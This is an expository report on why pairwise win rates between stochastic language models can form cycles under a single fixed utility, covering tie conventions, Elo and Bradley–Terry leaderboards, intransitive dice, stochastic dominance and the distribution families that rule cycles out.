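# Intransitive win rates between stochastic models under a fixed utility

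## What does a win rate between two models measure?

In the evaluation of language models, a win rate is the probability that a rater judges a random output from one model to be better than a random output from another. The outputs are random because a language model computes a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt and samples from it, so the same prompt can yield a good answer on one try and a poor one on the next. Comparing two models therefore means comparing two distributions. A common method is to draw one output from each, show the pair to a person or another model, ask which is better, and repeat.

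Win rates don't always put models in order from strongest to weakest. Model A can usually beat model B, B can usually beat model C, and C can usually beat A, even when every rater agrees on exactly how good each output is. Mathematicians have known about this effect since 1959, mostly from dice.

### Utility and win rate

A model here is any system that, given a prompt, draws its output from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a policy. The utility of an output is a fixed number that measures how good the output is, and it is the same for all raters. Real raters disagree and make mistakes, but this report assumes they don't, because win rates can be intransitive even without disagreement or error. Given two outputs, a rater picks the one with the higher utility and declares a tie if the utilities are equal.

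Write X and Y for two models, x and y for independent draws from them, and u for the utility. The win rate of X over Y is then

W(X, Y) = P(u(x) > u(y)) + ½ · P(u(x) = u(y)).

X beats Y if W(X, Y) is above one half. The second term counts each tie as half a win for each model, so W(X, Y) and W(Y, X) add up to 1.

Real evaluations use many prompts. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) takes the expected preference between two models' outputs on each prompt, then averages over a distribution of prompts. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on automatic raters, defines the win rate between two language models in the same way. A win rate therefore depends on the collection of prompts and can change with it even if the models stay the same. The two models' outputs are independent draws only when the prompt is fixed, because across a mixed collection both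 models tend to do well on the easy prompts and badly on the hard ones. The following example uses a single prompt, which is enough to produce the puzzle.

Model A produces an output of utility 1 with probability 0.4 and utility 4 with probability 0.6. Model B produces an output of utility 2 with probability 0.7 and utility 5 with probability 0.3. Four pairs of outputs can occur.

| Utility of A's output | Utility of B's output | Probability of the pair | Better output |
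|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | B's |
| 1 | 5 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | B's |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | A's |
| 4 | 5 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | B's |

B has the better output in the first, second and fourth rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.58. So B's win rate over A is 0.58, and A's win rate over B is 0.42.

The size of the margin does not affect the win rate. B's win by 5 to 4 counts as much as its win by 5 to 1. Raising the utility of B's best output from 5 to 500 would leave the win rate at 0.58, because the formula uses only the order of the utilities.

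### What to do with ties

Counting a tie as half a win is a convention that not all evaluators follow. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) follows it, adding half the tied judgments to the wins, dividing by the total number of judgments, and treating 0.5 as parity. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties and describes this as a best case, because decisive votes carry the most information about which model is ahead. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side.

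These choices can change the win rate a lot. Suppose one model wins 6% of comparisons, loses 4% and ties 90%. Its win rate is 51% if ties are split, 60% if they are discarded and 6% if they count as wins for neither model. Under the last rule, 50% no longer means parity. Two copies of model B would tie 58% of the time (both score 2, or both score 5), so each would have a win rate of only 21%. This matters little in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, because after rounding to three decimals only 4 of 168 pairs of agents tie on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other.

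Whether ties are split or discarded does not affect which model beats the other. Under both rules, a model's win rate is above one half exactly when it wins more comparisons than it loses, so any cycle found under one rule also appears under the other.

### The same quantity in statistics

Statisticians were using win rates long before language models existed, and call the win rate between two independent random quantities the probability of superiority. The Mann–Whitney statistic, used to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another, is the sample version. It is the fraction of all pairs, with one member from each group, in which the first group's member is larger, with ties again counting half.

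In machine learning, the win rate appears as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a classifier separates positive cases from negative ones. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case, which is the win rate of the positives over the negatives.

Clinical researchers use the win rate on a different scale. They pair each patient in one arm of a trial with each patient in another and count a win whenever the first patient goes longer without the event in question, such as death. The number of wins divided by the number of losses is the win ratio. According to *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (Demler and Demler, 2023), the win ratio equals the AUC divided by one minus the AUC when there are no ties. Model B's win rate of 0.58 over A is therefore a win ratio of 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38. A higher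 AUC always gives a higher win ratio, so any cycle in one measure also appears in the other.

Demler and Demler report a circle of four treatment arms in a randomized trial with 25,371 participants. Each arm did better on survival than the next, and the last did better than the first. The win ratios were very weak and might be due to chance, but the mathematical point does not depend on that trial. Some distributions form circles in the long run, and a larger sample will not remove them.

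### Where win rates appear today

Leaderboards seldom print the win rate between two models as such. More often they publish something computed from many of them.

Arena is a public site where visitors chat with AI models, compare their answers and vote blind. The site turns the votes into Elo scores, a type of rating from chess. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026 with 1527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth.

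AA-Briefcase applies the same approach to longer work. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) added it to its Intelligence Index in September to test models on projects that would take a knowledge worker weeks and that come with thousands of source files. Version 1.1 has 91 tasks. The firm compares models in pairs on task success, analytical quality and presentation, and combines the results into one Elo score. This score makes up 15% of version 5.0 of the index, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

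*Ground, Iterate, Trace* reports win rates, but each is averaged over all tasks and all the other entries in the comparison, so it depends on which other entries are included. On BioXArena, one of the paper's two benchmarks, these include the human reference. AlpacaEval, an older leaderboard, avoids this dependence by comparing every model with one fixed baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites AlpacaEval win rates of 26.5% for Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and 25.6% for Claude 3 Sonnet. These win rates against the baseline don't measure how often Qwen's answer would beat Claude's, and inferring that Qwen would come out slightly ahead assumes transitivity.

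Most of these tables are based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each item i a single score s(i) and sets the chance that i beats j to 1/(1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))). This is a logistic function of the difference in scores, so equal scores give an even chance and a wide gap makes a win for the higher-scored item nearly certain. An Elo score, as leaderboards use the term, is a Bradley–Terry score on the scale of chess ratings. A lead of 400 points on that scale means odds of 10 to 1, and Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of 7 points over Argon means an expected win rate of about 51%.

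*EmoPrefer* (2025), a study of whether language models can predict people's preferences about descriptions of emotion, ranks models with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that has an extra parameter for how often ties occur. Leaderboards use the formula to score whole models. The training method that Munos and colleagues set out to replace uses it to score single outputs, and the learned function that assigns those scores is called a reward model. In both uses each item gets one number, so the formula cannot represent a cycle in which A is favored over B, B over C, and C over A.

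### From dice to language models

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Scientific American's *How Warren Buffett Rigged a Dice Game with Bill Gates* uses "is older than" as an example. If Alicia was born before Bruno, and Bruno before Cassandra, Alicia must be the oldest of the three. The simplest failure of transitivity is a cycle, a set of models in which each beats the next, and the last beats the first, more than half the time.

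Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła were the first to notice that such cycles exist. According to *Intransitive Dice* (Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues, 2016), their short 1959 note showed, without mentioning dice, that there are three independent random variables such that the first probably exceeds the second, the second probably exceeds the third, and the third probably exceeds the first. Trybuła worked out the details and proofs in two later papers, beginning with *On the paradox of three random variables* (1961). Models A and B above come from an example by Demler and Demler that closely resembles the one in the 1959 note, and a third model completes the cycle.

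The statistician Bradley Efron devised the dice some years later, and Martin Gardner made them famous in 1970 in his *Scientific American* column on mathematical games. Efron's four dice have the faces (0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4), (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3), (2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6) and (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5). Each die beats the next one in the list with probability 2/3, and the last beats the first with the same probability. No die is the strongest, so whoever picks second has an advantage. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Roll Dice and Get Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023) retells Bill Gates's story that Warren Buffett once offered him first choice from such a set, and that Gates examined the dice and asked Buffett to choose first.

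A die is a simple stochastic model. Its faces are the possible outputs, the number on each face is the utility of that output, and a roll is a sample. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Munos and colleagues extended the dice paradox to models that generate text. They also note that cycles can arise separately from disagreement between people. Each person in a population may have transitive preferences while the preferences averaged over the population are cyclic, which is an old problem in voting theory. The dice form a cycle even though everyone ranks their faces the same way.

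Utilities are numbers, so "has a higher utility than" is transitive among single outputs. If one output is drawn from each of three models, the three can always be ranked from best to worst, possibly with ties. Whether one model "usually produces the better output" than another depends on the majority of draws, and the draws in which X does better than Y need not be the same as those in which Y does better than Z. For some models X, Y and Z and a single fixed utility, W(X, Y), W(Y, Z) and W(Z, X) are all greater than one half.

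## How can three models with one fixed utility beat each other in a circle?

In an appendix, Munos and colleagues build a circle by dividing the whole numbers from 1 to 9 among three models, here called Q, R and S. Q produces an output of utility 2, 4 or 9, R an output of utility 1, 6 or 8, and S an output of utility 3, 5 or 7. Each model picks among its three outputs with equal probability, so comparing any two models gives nine equally likely pairs of outputs. No number appears twice, so there are no ties.

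| Contest | Pairs that the first model wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q against R | 2–1, 4–1, 9–1, 9–6, 9–8 | 5/9 |
| R against S | 6–3, 6–5, 8–3, 8–5, 8–7 | 5/9 |
| S against Q | 3–2, 5–2, 5–4, 7–2, 7–4 | 5/9 |

Q beats R, R beats S and S beats Q, each about 56% of the time. Mean utility doesn't separate the models either, because each model's three numbers add up to 15, for a mean of 5.

Q can beat R more often than not, despite having the same mean, because the win rate doesn't take into account how much a model wins by. Q's five wins over R have margins of 1, 3, 8, 3 and 1, and R's four wins over Q have margins of 4, 6, 2 and 4. Both sets of margins add up to 16, so R wins less often but by more on average.

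### A circle among unequal models

The models in a circle can have different means. Models A and B from the earlier example form a circle with a third model, C, which always produces an output of utility 3. Suppose the prompt asks how to get a red wine stain out of a wool rug.

| Utility | Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice to use chlorine bleach, which damages wool | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
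| 2 | Advice to call a professional cleaner, and nothing else | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | The usual method: blot, then cold water and mild detergent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | The usual method, plus a warning to test it on a hidden corner | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | The method, the warning and a way to treat a dried stain | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

B beats A 58% of the time, as calculated earlier. C beats B 70% of the time, whenever B only recommends a cleaner, and A beats C 60% of the time, whenever A avoids the bleach. The three models therefore beat each other in a circle. Whatever numbers we choose, the lowest of three such win rates cannot exceed about 62%.

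The mean utilities are 2.8 for A, 2.9 for B and 3.0 for C. The model with the higher mean wins more often in two of the three contests, B against A and C against B. In the third, A wins more often than C, even though A has the lowest mean and C the highest.

Model A usually gives a good answer but sometimes a harmful one. Model B is usually unhelpful but occasionally excellent, and model C is always adequate. C beats B because most of B's answers are unhelpful, and A beats C because most of A's answers are good. B beats A because B's excellent answers beat all of A's answers, and B's unhelpful answers beat A's harmful ones.

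The circle can also occur with continuous utilities, as Demler and Demler show with distributions of the same three shapes. The first mostly yields low values but occasionally very high ones, the second stays close to 0.59, and the third mirrors the first, with mostly decent values and occasional very low ones. Their means are 1.0, 0.59 and 0.18, which differ far more than the means of A, B and C. All three win rates around the circle are still between 0.55 and 0.56.

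### Where the proof of transitivity fails

Three models can beat each other in a circle because each comparison uses fresh draws, so B's answer against A need not be the same as its answer against C. Many of B's wins over A come from its excellent answers, and all its losses to C come from its unhelpful ones. A circle is impossible among any three particular answers, because if B's answer is better than A's and C's is better than B's, then C's must be better than A's.

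Drawing the answers only once would not help. Suppose that an evaluator takes one answer from each model and ranks all three.

| A's answer | B's answer | C's answer | Probability | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.28 | C, B, A |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.12 | B, C, A |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.42 | A, C, B |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.18 | B, A, C |

Adding up the rows gives the same win rates as before. The natural argument works only when B beats A and C beats B in the same row. This happens only in the top row, which has probability 0.28. That is the smallest possible overlap between two events with probabilities 0.58 and 0.70, since the probability that at least one of them occurs can't exceed 1. The argument therefore proves only that C beats A at least 28% of the time. C also beats A in the second row, which brings the total to 40%, still less than half.

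Comparing all three models at once does not reveal the circle. A has the best of the three answers 42% of the time, B 30% and C 28%, which looks like a clear ranking with A on top, although A loses to B when only those two are compared. *Intransitive Machines* (Poddiakov, 2018) likewise notes that rolling a whole set of intransitive dice at once does not reveal the circle, because intransitivity is a property of comparisons between pairs.

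Average margins cannot form a circle. The average margin between two models is the difference between their mean utilities, so margins add up along a chain. B leads A by 0.1 and C leads B by 0.1, so C must lead A by 0.2. Win rates don't add up this way because they count how often a model wins, not by how much. A beats C by 1 point 60% of the time and loses by 2 points 40% of the time, so A wins more often even though it is 0.2 points behind on average.

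*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a reason to discard margins. If raters only ever choose between two answers, nobody observes a numerical reward directly, so it is unclear whether the numbers mean anything beyond how they rank the answers. *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* (2013), a statistics blog post, makes the opposing case with a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others. Whether the treatment is good depends on how much better or worse the patients get, which a count of the patients in each group doesn't measure. According to the post, tests based only on order still weigh the benefits against the harms, but the weighting changes with the treatment used for comparison.

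### Each opponent rescales utility

A short formula shows how the terms change. For a model Y and a utility level t, let F_Y(t) be the share of Y's outputs that fall below t, plus half the share that fall exactly at t:

F_Y(t) = P(u(y) < t) + ½ · P(u(y) = t).

Except in how it treats ties, this is the cumulative distribution function of Y's utility, which gives the probability that that utility is at or below a given level.

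Now fix one output x from a model X. The chance that x beats a fresh output from Y, with a tie counting as half, is F_Y(u(x)). Because the two models draw independently, knowing x reveals nothing about Y's output. Averaging over all the outputs that X might produce therefore gives the win rate:

W(X, Y) = E[F_Y(u(x))].

The win rate of X over Y is the average of F_Y(u(x)) over X's answers x, where u(x) is the utility of x and F_Y is the cumulative distribution function of Y's utilities. Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues (2016), in *Rank-Based Procedures in Factorial Designs*, write this average as an integral of one distribution function with respect to the other, with the same rule for ties. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, state it for language models and call F_Y(u(x)) the calibrated reward of x.

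For the three models, F converts the five utility levels as follows.

| Utility of the answer | Value against A | Value against B | Value against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |

B's answers have utility 2 with probability 0.7 and utility 5 with probability 0.3, so B's win rate over A is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58. C's win rate over B is 0.70, the entry for utility 3 in B's column. A's win rate over C is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60.

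The values in each column never decrease from top to bottom, so changing the opponent never reverses the order of two answers, but it does change how much the better answer gains. Improving an answer from 2 to 3 gains nothing against A, which never produces anything between those levels, but it gains 0.35 against B and 0.50 against C. Improving an answer from 4 to 5 gains 0.30 against A and nothing against C. B's excellent answers therefore win more often than its good ones against A, but not against C. Each answer's utility stays fixed, but the three win rates in the circle are averages of three different functions of that utility.

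### One fixed opponent removes the circle

If every model faces the same opponent, each model gets a single number, its average on that opponent's column of the table, so the resulting order is transitive. Against B, for instance, C scores 0.70, B itself scores 0.50 and A scores 0.42. This also holds for a mix of prompts, because averaging over prompts still leaves one number per model. A different shared opponent can produce a different order, however. *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* also states the converse, that every transitive test amounts to reducing each sample to one number and comparing the numbers.

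The fixed opponent can also be an equal mixture of Q, R and S, which produces each number from 1 to 9 with equal probability. Its F is (t − ½)/9, which is linear in t, so a model's win rate against the mixture depends only on the model's mean. Q, R and S all have a mean of 5, so each has a win rate of exactly one half. *Success-Odds* (2020) reports the same outcome for three six-sided dice, (1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7), (3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9) and (1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9). Each die beats the next in the circle with a win rate of 0.57, and all three tie against a die that mixes them.

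The mixture has to stay fixed. Brunner and colleagues show that if each group's weight in the pool depends on its sample size, a distribution's win rate against the pool can change even when the distributions stay the same. They take three normal distributions with means of 1, 0 and −1 and the same spread. With 20, 10 and 5 samples respectively, the middle distribution has a win rate of 0.388 against the pool. With 5, 10 and 20 samples, its win rate is 0.612. They weight the distributions equally instead, which gives 0.5 in both cases.

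Researchers who modify a language model often use the original model as the fixed opponent. Sriraman and Block do this in their analysis of best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. They note that any other model could be the opponent, as in AlpacaEval. Win rates against a fixed opponent are easy to calculate from the opponent's cumulative distribution. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses an answer's position in the original model's distribution as a training reward, includes a proof that the original model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on this scale if there are no ties. The highest of N such values averages N/(N + 1), so if the reward model orders answers correctly, the better of two answers beats the original model 2/3 of the time, and the best of four beats it 4/5 of the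 time.

Changing the opponent at every step is riskier. Suppose a developer starts with A and replaces the current model whenever a new one beats it. B replaces A with a win rate of 0.58, and C replaces B with a win rate of 0.70. The next model produces utility 0.9 with probability 0.4 and utility 3.9 with probability 0.6. It replaces C with a win rate of 0.60. But this model is A with 0.1 subtracted from every output, and it would win only 24% of comparisons with A. After three successive wins, the developer has a worse model than at the start. This could not happen if each replacement had to raise the win rate against one fixed opponent, because a model with worse outputs throughout can never have a higher win rate against the same opponent.

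In 2021, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wanted a language model to continue fan fiction without ever describing anyone getting injured. A classifier judged whether each continuation contained an injury, and the system kept drawing continuations until one passed. The filtering was not supposed to make the stories worse. In the test described in *Redwood Research’s current project*, a person compares two continuations of a random prompt, one from the unfiltered model and one through the filter, and picks the better one. The filtered continuation should win at least about half the time. Redwood called this criterion "kind of badly behaved", but considered it acceptable because it would always compare against the same unfiltered model.

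The team kept to this design in its later experiments. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested four versions of the filter, each on 5,000 prompts, counting a tie as half a win. The filtered continuations had win rates between 49.2% and 49.6% against the unfiltered model, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. At these settings the filters rejected 50% to 60% of continuations, so the loss of quality was small for such strict filters. Because all four win rates were measured against the same model, they lie on one scale and cannot form a circle. They don't measure how often one filter's continuations would beat another's, but Redwood only wanted to know whether filtering made the original model worse.

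### A circle without sampling

Models without random outputs can also beat each other in a circle if they are compared on several prompts. A language model can run deterministically, for example by always choosing the most probable next word, so that the same prompt always produces the same answer. On a single prompt, each deterministic model then has one fixed utility, so three of them can't form a circle.

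The numbers from 1 to 9 are also enough when Q, R and S are deterministic models. Each model's three numbers are then the utilities of its answers to three shared prompts.

| Prompt | Q | R | S | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | S, Q, R |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | R, S, Q |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | Q, R, S |

Q beats R on prompts 1 and 3, R beats S on prompts 2 and 3, and S beats Q on prompts 1 and 2, so each model beats the next with a win rate of 2/3. In each pair, the winner scores 1 point higher on two prompts and 2 points lower on the other, so all three models have the same mean score.

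The win rates are higher than the 5/9 in the random version because each answer is now compared only with the other model's answer to the same prompt. Of the nine possible pairs between Q and R, six would match answers to different prompts, and each model would win three of those. Without those six pairs, Q wins two of the remaining three.

The rescaling also works here, one prompt at a time. A deterministic opponent has only one utility on each prompt, so its F jumps from 0 to 1 at that utility. R's utilities on the three prompts are 1, 6 and 8, and S's are 3, 5 and 7. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its utility is higher than its opponent's.

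The rankings in the last column follow the pattern of Condorcet's 18th-century voting paradox, in which individually consistent voters produce circular majorities. Each ranking is another one with its top entry moved to the bottom, and the prompts correspond to the voters. Munos and colleagues use the same nine scores for three people rating three answers to one prompt, so their circle comes from disagreement between raters. Three prompts can produce the same circle with a single rater.

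Poddiakov removes both the randomness and the shared prompts by using the numbers as pencil lengths. The numbers come from a magic square, a grid in which every row and column has the same sum. If we compare each pencil in one set of three with each pencil in the next, the first set has the longer pencil in five of the nine pairs. The three sets therefore beat each other in the same circle as the random models.

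## When is a cycle impossible?

Three models cannot form a cycle on a prompt if one of them has first-order stochastic dominance over another. Model X dominates model Y if, for every quality threshold, X is at least as likely as Y to produce an output above it.

*Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) defines dominance with cumulative distribution functions. X dominates Y if F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) at every utility level t. The better model has the lower curve because F(t) is the share of outputs with utility no higher than t. The definition is the same whether outputs exactly at t count in full or as half. With those outputs counted in full, the shares for the three-model example are as follows.

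| Utility level | A, share at or below | B, share at or below | C, share at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of these models dominates another. A's share is above B's at level 1, below it at levels 2 and 3, and above it again at level 4. C has the lowest share at level 2 and the highest at level 3.

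### What dominance implies

Dominance is transitive. If F_X is nowhere above F_Y, and F_Y is nowhere above F_Z, then F_X is nowhere above F_Z.

It also implies a mean at least as high. The difference between two means is the area between the two curves, a standard identity that Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, use in their proofs:

E[u(x)] − E[u(y)] = ∫ (F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) dt.

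If X dominates Y, the integrand is never negative, so the difference isn't either.

For win rates, take any opponent Z. The two win rates in a contest add up to 1, so

W(X, Z) = 1 − W(Z, X) = 1 − E[F_X(u(z))].

F_Y is at least as large as F_X everywhere, so replacing F_X with F_Y cannot increase the right-hand side, which becomes W(Y, Z). A dominant model therefore does at least as well against every opponent as the model it dominates. If the opponent is a second copy of Y, this gives W(X, Y) ≥ W(Y, Y) = 1/2.

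Neither implication holds in reverse, and models A and B are a counterexample to both. B beats A 58% of the time and has the higher mean, 2.9 against 2.8. But B does not dominate A, because 60% of A's answers score above 3, compared with 30% of B's.

Dominance is a stronger condition than a higher mean partly because changing the answers' utilities without changing their order doesn't affect it. If the bleach answer had utility 1.9 instead of 1, the five answers would keep their order and every win rate would stay the same, but A's mean would rise from 2.8 to 3.16 and become the highest of the three. Arnold and colleagues explain that X dominates Y exactly when every increasing function of utility has at least as high an average under X as under Y. They add that no finite set of inequalities between means, variances and higher moments can guarantee dominance.

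### Why the curves in a cycle must cross

Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, and suppose one of these models dominates another. The labels can start anywhere in the cycle, so let the two models be X and Y. Y cannot dominate X, because Y would then win at least half of their comparisons, so X dominates Y. Then X does at least as well against Z as Y does. Since Y beats Z, X also beats Z, which contradicts the assumption that Z beats X.

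Three models can form a cycle only if none of them dominates another, so each pair of distribution curves must cross. If one model does dominate another, the cycle is impossible even when the third model's curve crosses both of theirs.

Longer cycles can contain a model that dominates another. In the earlier example of successive replacements, A, B, C and the slightly worse copy of A form a cycle of four, although A dominates the copy. The dominated model can be removed from such a cycle, because the model that dominates it also beats the next model in the cycle. Removing the copy leaves a cycle in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A.

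The proof assumes that the draws are independent. De Santis, Malinovsky and Spizzichino (2019), in *Stochastic precedence and minima among dependent variables*, point out that without independence, a dominant variable can lose more often than it wins. This matters when an evaluator compares models prompt by prompt.

| Prompt | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
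| 2 | 2.1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 | 2 |

To rule out a cycle over a collection of prompts, X has to dominate Y on every prompt, not just in the pooled scores. In an example with three models and three prompts, the second model beats the first on prompts 1 and 2, the third beats the second on prompts 1 and 3, and the first beats the third on prompts 2 and 3. Each of these win rates is two thirds, so the models form a cycle, even though the first dominates both of the others in the pooled scores.

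### Distributions that cannot form a cycle

Some kinds of distribution never produce a cycle among themselves. The simplest is pass or fail. If X passes with probability p_X and Y with probability p_Y, and ties count as half, Demler and Demler show that

W(X, Y) = ½ + (p_X − p_Y)/2.

A cycle is impossible when outputs can only pass or fail and a tie counts as half a win. A model with pass rate p then has a win rate of 1/2 + (p − q)/2 over a model with pass rate q, so a model that passes 80% of the time has a win rate of 55% over one that passes 70% of the time. The model with the higher pass rate always has a win rate above 50%, so a cycle would require a model to have a higher pass rate than itself. Because the formula is linear, it also holds for averages over many prompts, and it doesn't require independent draws.

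With three grades, a cycle is still impossible on a single prompt. Let b be the share of a model's outputs with the lowest grade and g the share with the highest. X beats Y exactly when X has the higher value of (1 − b)/(1 − g), so a single number per model again determines the ranking. Four grades are enough for a cycle. Suppose A scores 1 with probability 0.45 and 4 with probability 0.55, B scores 2 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, and C always scores 3. Then B beats A 56% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. Over several prompts, even three grades can produce a cycle. Without the extra 0.1, the deterministic models above use only the scores 1, 2 and 3, and they still beat each other with the same win rates.

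Normal distributions cannot form a cycle either, even if their spreads differ. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, and its mean is the difference of the two means. *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026) uses this in a short proof that gives the win rate as

W(X, Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y)/√(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where μ is a model's mean, σ is its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The spreads affect the size of the win rate but not which side of one half it falls on, so the model with the higher mean wins. Two normal curves with different spreads always cross, so neither model dominates the other. Crossing curves are therefore necessary for a three-model cycle, but not sufficient.

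The same reasoning covers all symmetric distributions. If X and Y are each symmetric around a center, the difference between independent draws is symmetric around the gap between their centers. X can win more than half the time only if its center is higher, and centers can't form a cycle. This holds even when the models come from different symmetric families. *The Nontransitivity Problem for Three Continuous Random Variables* (Lebedev, 2019) rules out cycles for many classical families, including the symmetric uniform, normal, logistic, Laplace and Cauchy distributions.

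Because win rates depend only on order, the utilities need not be symmetric, provided the same increasing transformation makes them symmetric for every model. Demler and Demler use this to extend the result to log-normal distributions, which become normal after taking logarithms.

In the last of these families, every model has the same distribution shifted up or down the utility scale. Trybuła proved in 1961 that such models are transitive. This is because shifting a distribution up lowers its cumulative curve or leaves it unchanged at every utility level, so the model shifted further up dominates.

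Exponential distributions also cannot form a cycle, because the one with the larger mean dominates the other. If X has mean m_X and Y has mean m_Y, X wins with probability m_X/(m_X + m_Y), so a model with a mean of 3 beats one with a mean of 2 in 60% of comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the mean as each model's score.

Best-of-N sampling gives another exact case. If the system always picks the best of its N answers, its output falls at or below t only when all N answers do, so its curve is the original model's curve raised to the power N. A larger N therefore always dominates a smaller one. Without ties, best-of-M beats best-of-N with probability M/(M + N), because each of the M + N answers is equally likely to be the best. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score of log N, so each doubling of N adds about 120 Elo points.

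### Do language models meet these conditions?

Pass/fail scoring is realistic for tasks with checkable answers, such as code that must pass tests or a math problem with one correct result. On such tasks a cycle in the true win rates is impossible, so any cycle in the data must come from chance or checking errors. If raters also compare style, completeness or clarity, a cycle in the true win rates is no longer ruled out.

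Symmetry is harder to justify. On an easy prompt, most answers may be close to the best possible, with an occasional bad failure. On a hard prompt, most may be poor, with an occasional success. The output distributions of models A and B have these two shapes. Of Q, R and S, the models that divide up the numbers from 1 to 9, only S is symmetric, because Q has one unusually high output and R has one unusually low output.

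A single asymmetric model is enough for a cycle. Suppose a symmetric model that scores 1.5, 2.9 or 4.3 with equal probability replaces B. The new model beats A 60% of the time, C beats the new model two thirds of the time, and A still beats C 60% of the time.

A model's utilities may not follow a normal distribution, even though many small influences often add up to a bell curve. For example, a model may interpret a question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, so that the utilities of its outputs form two separate bell curves. If we replace each utility in the three-model example with a narrow bell curve around the same value, A and B become mixtures of two normal distributions, and the win rates hardly change. Cycles can also form without separate clusters. Demler and Demler cite Lebedev's result that distributions with smooth polynomial curves can form cycles if the polynomials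 have degree four or higher.

Two models' distributions are shifted copies of each other only if one model improves on the other by the same amount across its whole range of outputs, which seems unlikely for models from different developers. Dominance is a weaker condition, and it is plausible when one model is much stronger than the other and both are fairly consistent. Among close competitors, small differences in the shapes of the distributions are enough to make the curves cross, so neither dominates.

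Even a perfect fit on each prompt doesn't rule out a cycle over many prompts. If we add a little normal noise to the deterministic versions of Q, R and S, every model's utility is normally distributed on every prompt, but the average win rates still form a cycle because the models rank differently on different prompts. Language models have different strengths, so a constant ranking across prompts is probably the least realistic of the conditions for transitivity.

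### When raters make mistakes

So far the rater has always picked the output with the higher utility. Real raters are more likely to make mistakes when two outputs are close in quality. A link function g describes this by turning the utility difference into the probability that the rater prefers the first output. The win rate becomes

W(X, Y) = E[g(u(x) − u(y))].

If the link is increasing and treats the two outputs alike, a dominant model still does at least as well against every opponent as the model it dominates does, so the proof that the curves must cross still holds. The shape of the link determines what happens to an existing cycle.

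Suppose g is linear, so that g(d) = ½ + c · d for some positive constant c. Averages pass straight through a linear function, which gives

W(X, Y) = ½ + c · (E[u(x)] − E[u(y)]).

The win rate now depends only on the difference between the means, so cycles are impossible. If utilities run from 1 to 5, c can be at most 1/8, because a larger value would give a probability above 1 for the widest gap. With c = 1/8, B beats A and C beats B 51.25% of the time, and C beats A 52.5% of the time. Q, R and S tie because their means are equal.

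*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for systems that act over many steps, if the strength of preference between two outcomes equals their difference in reward, the policies that do best in pairwise comparison are exactly those with the highest average reward. This condition requires strengths of preference to add up as margins do, so the strength of preference for A over C must equal that for A over B plus that for B over C.

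A linear link is not a natural description of raters, however. On a scale from 1 to 5 with c = 1/8, a rater would prefer an answer of utility 4 to one of utility 2 only 75% of the time, and would be certain only when comparing a 5 with a 1. The Bradley–Terry formula uses a logistic link instead, which is steep near zero and flattens out for large differences:

g(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d/s)).

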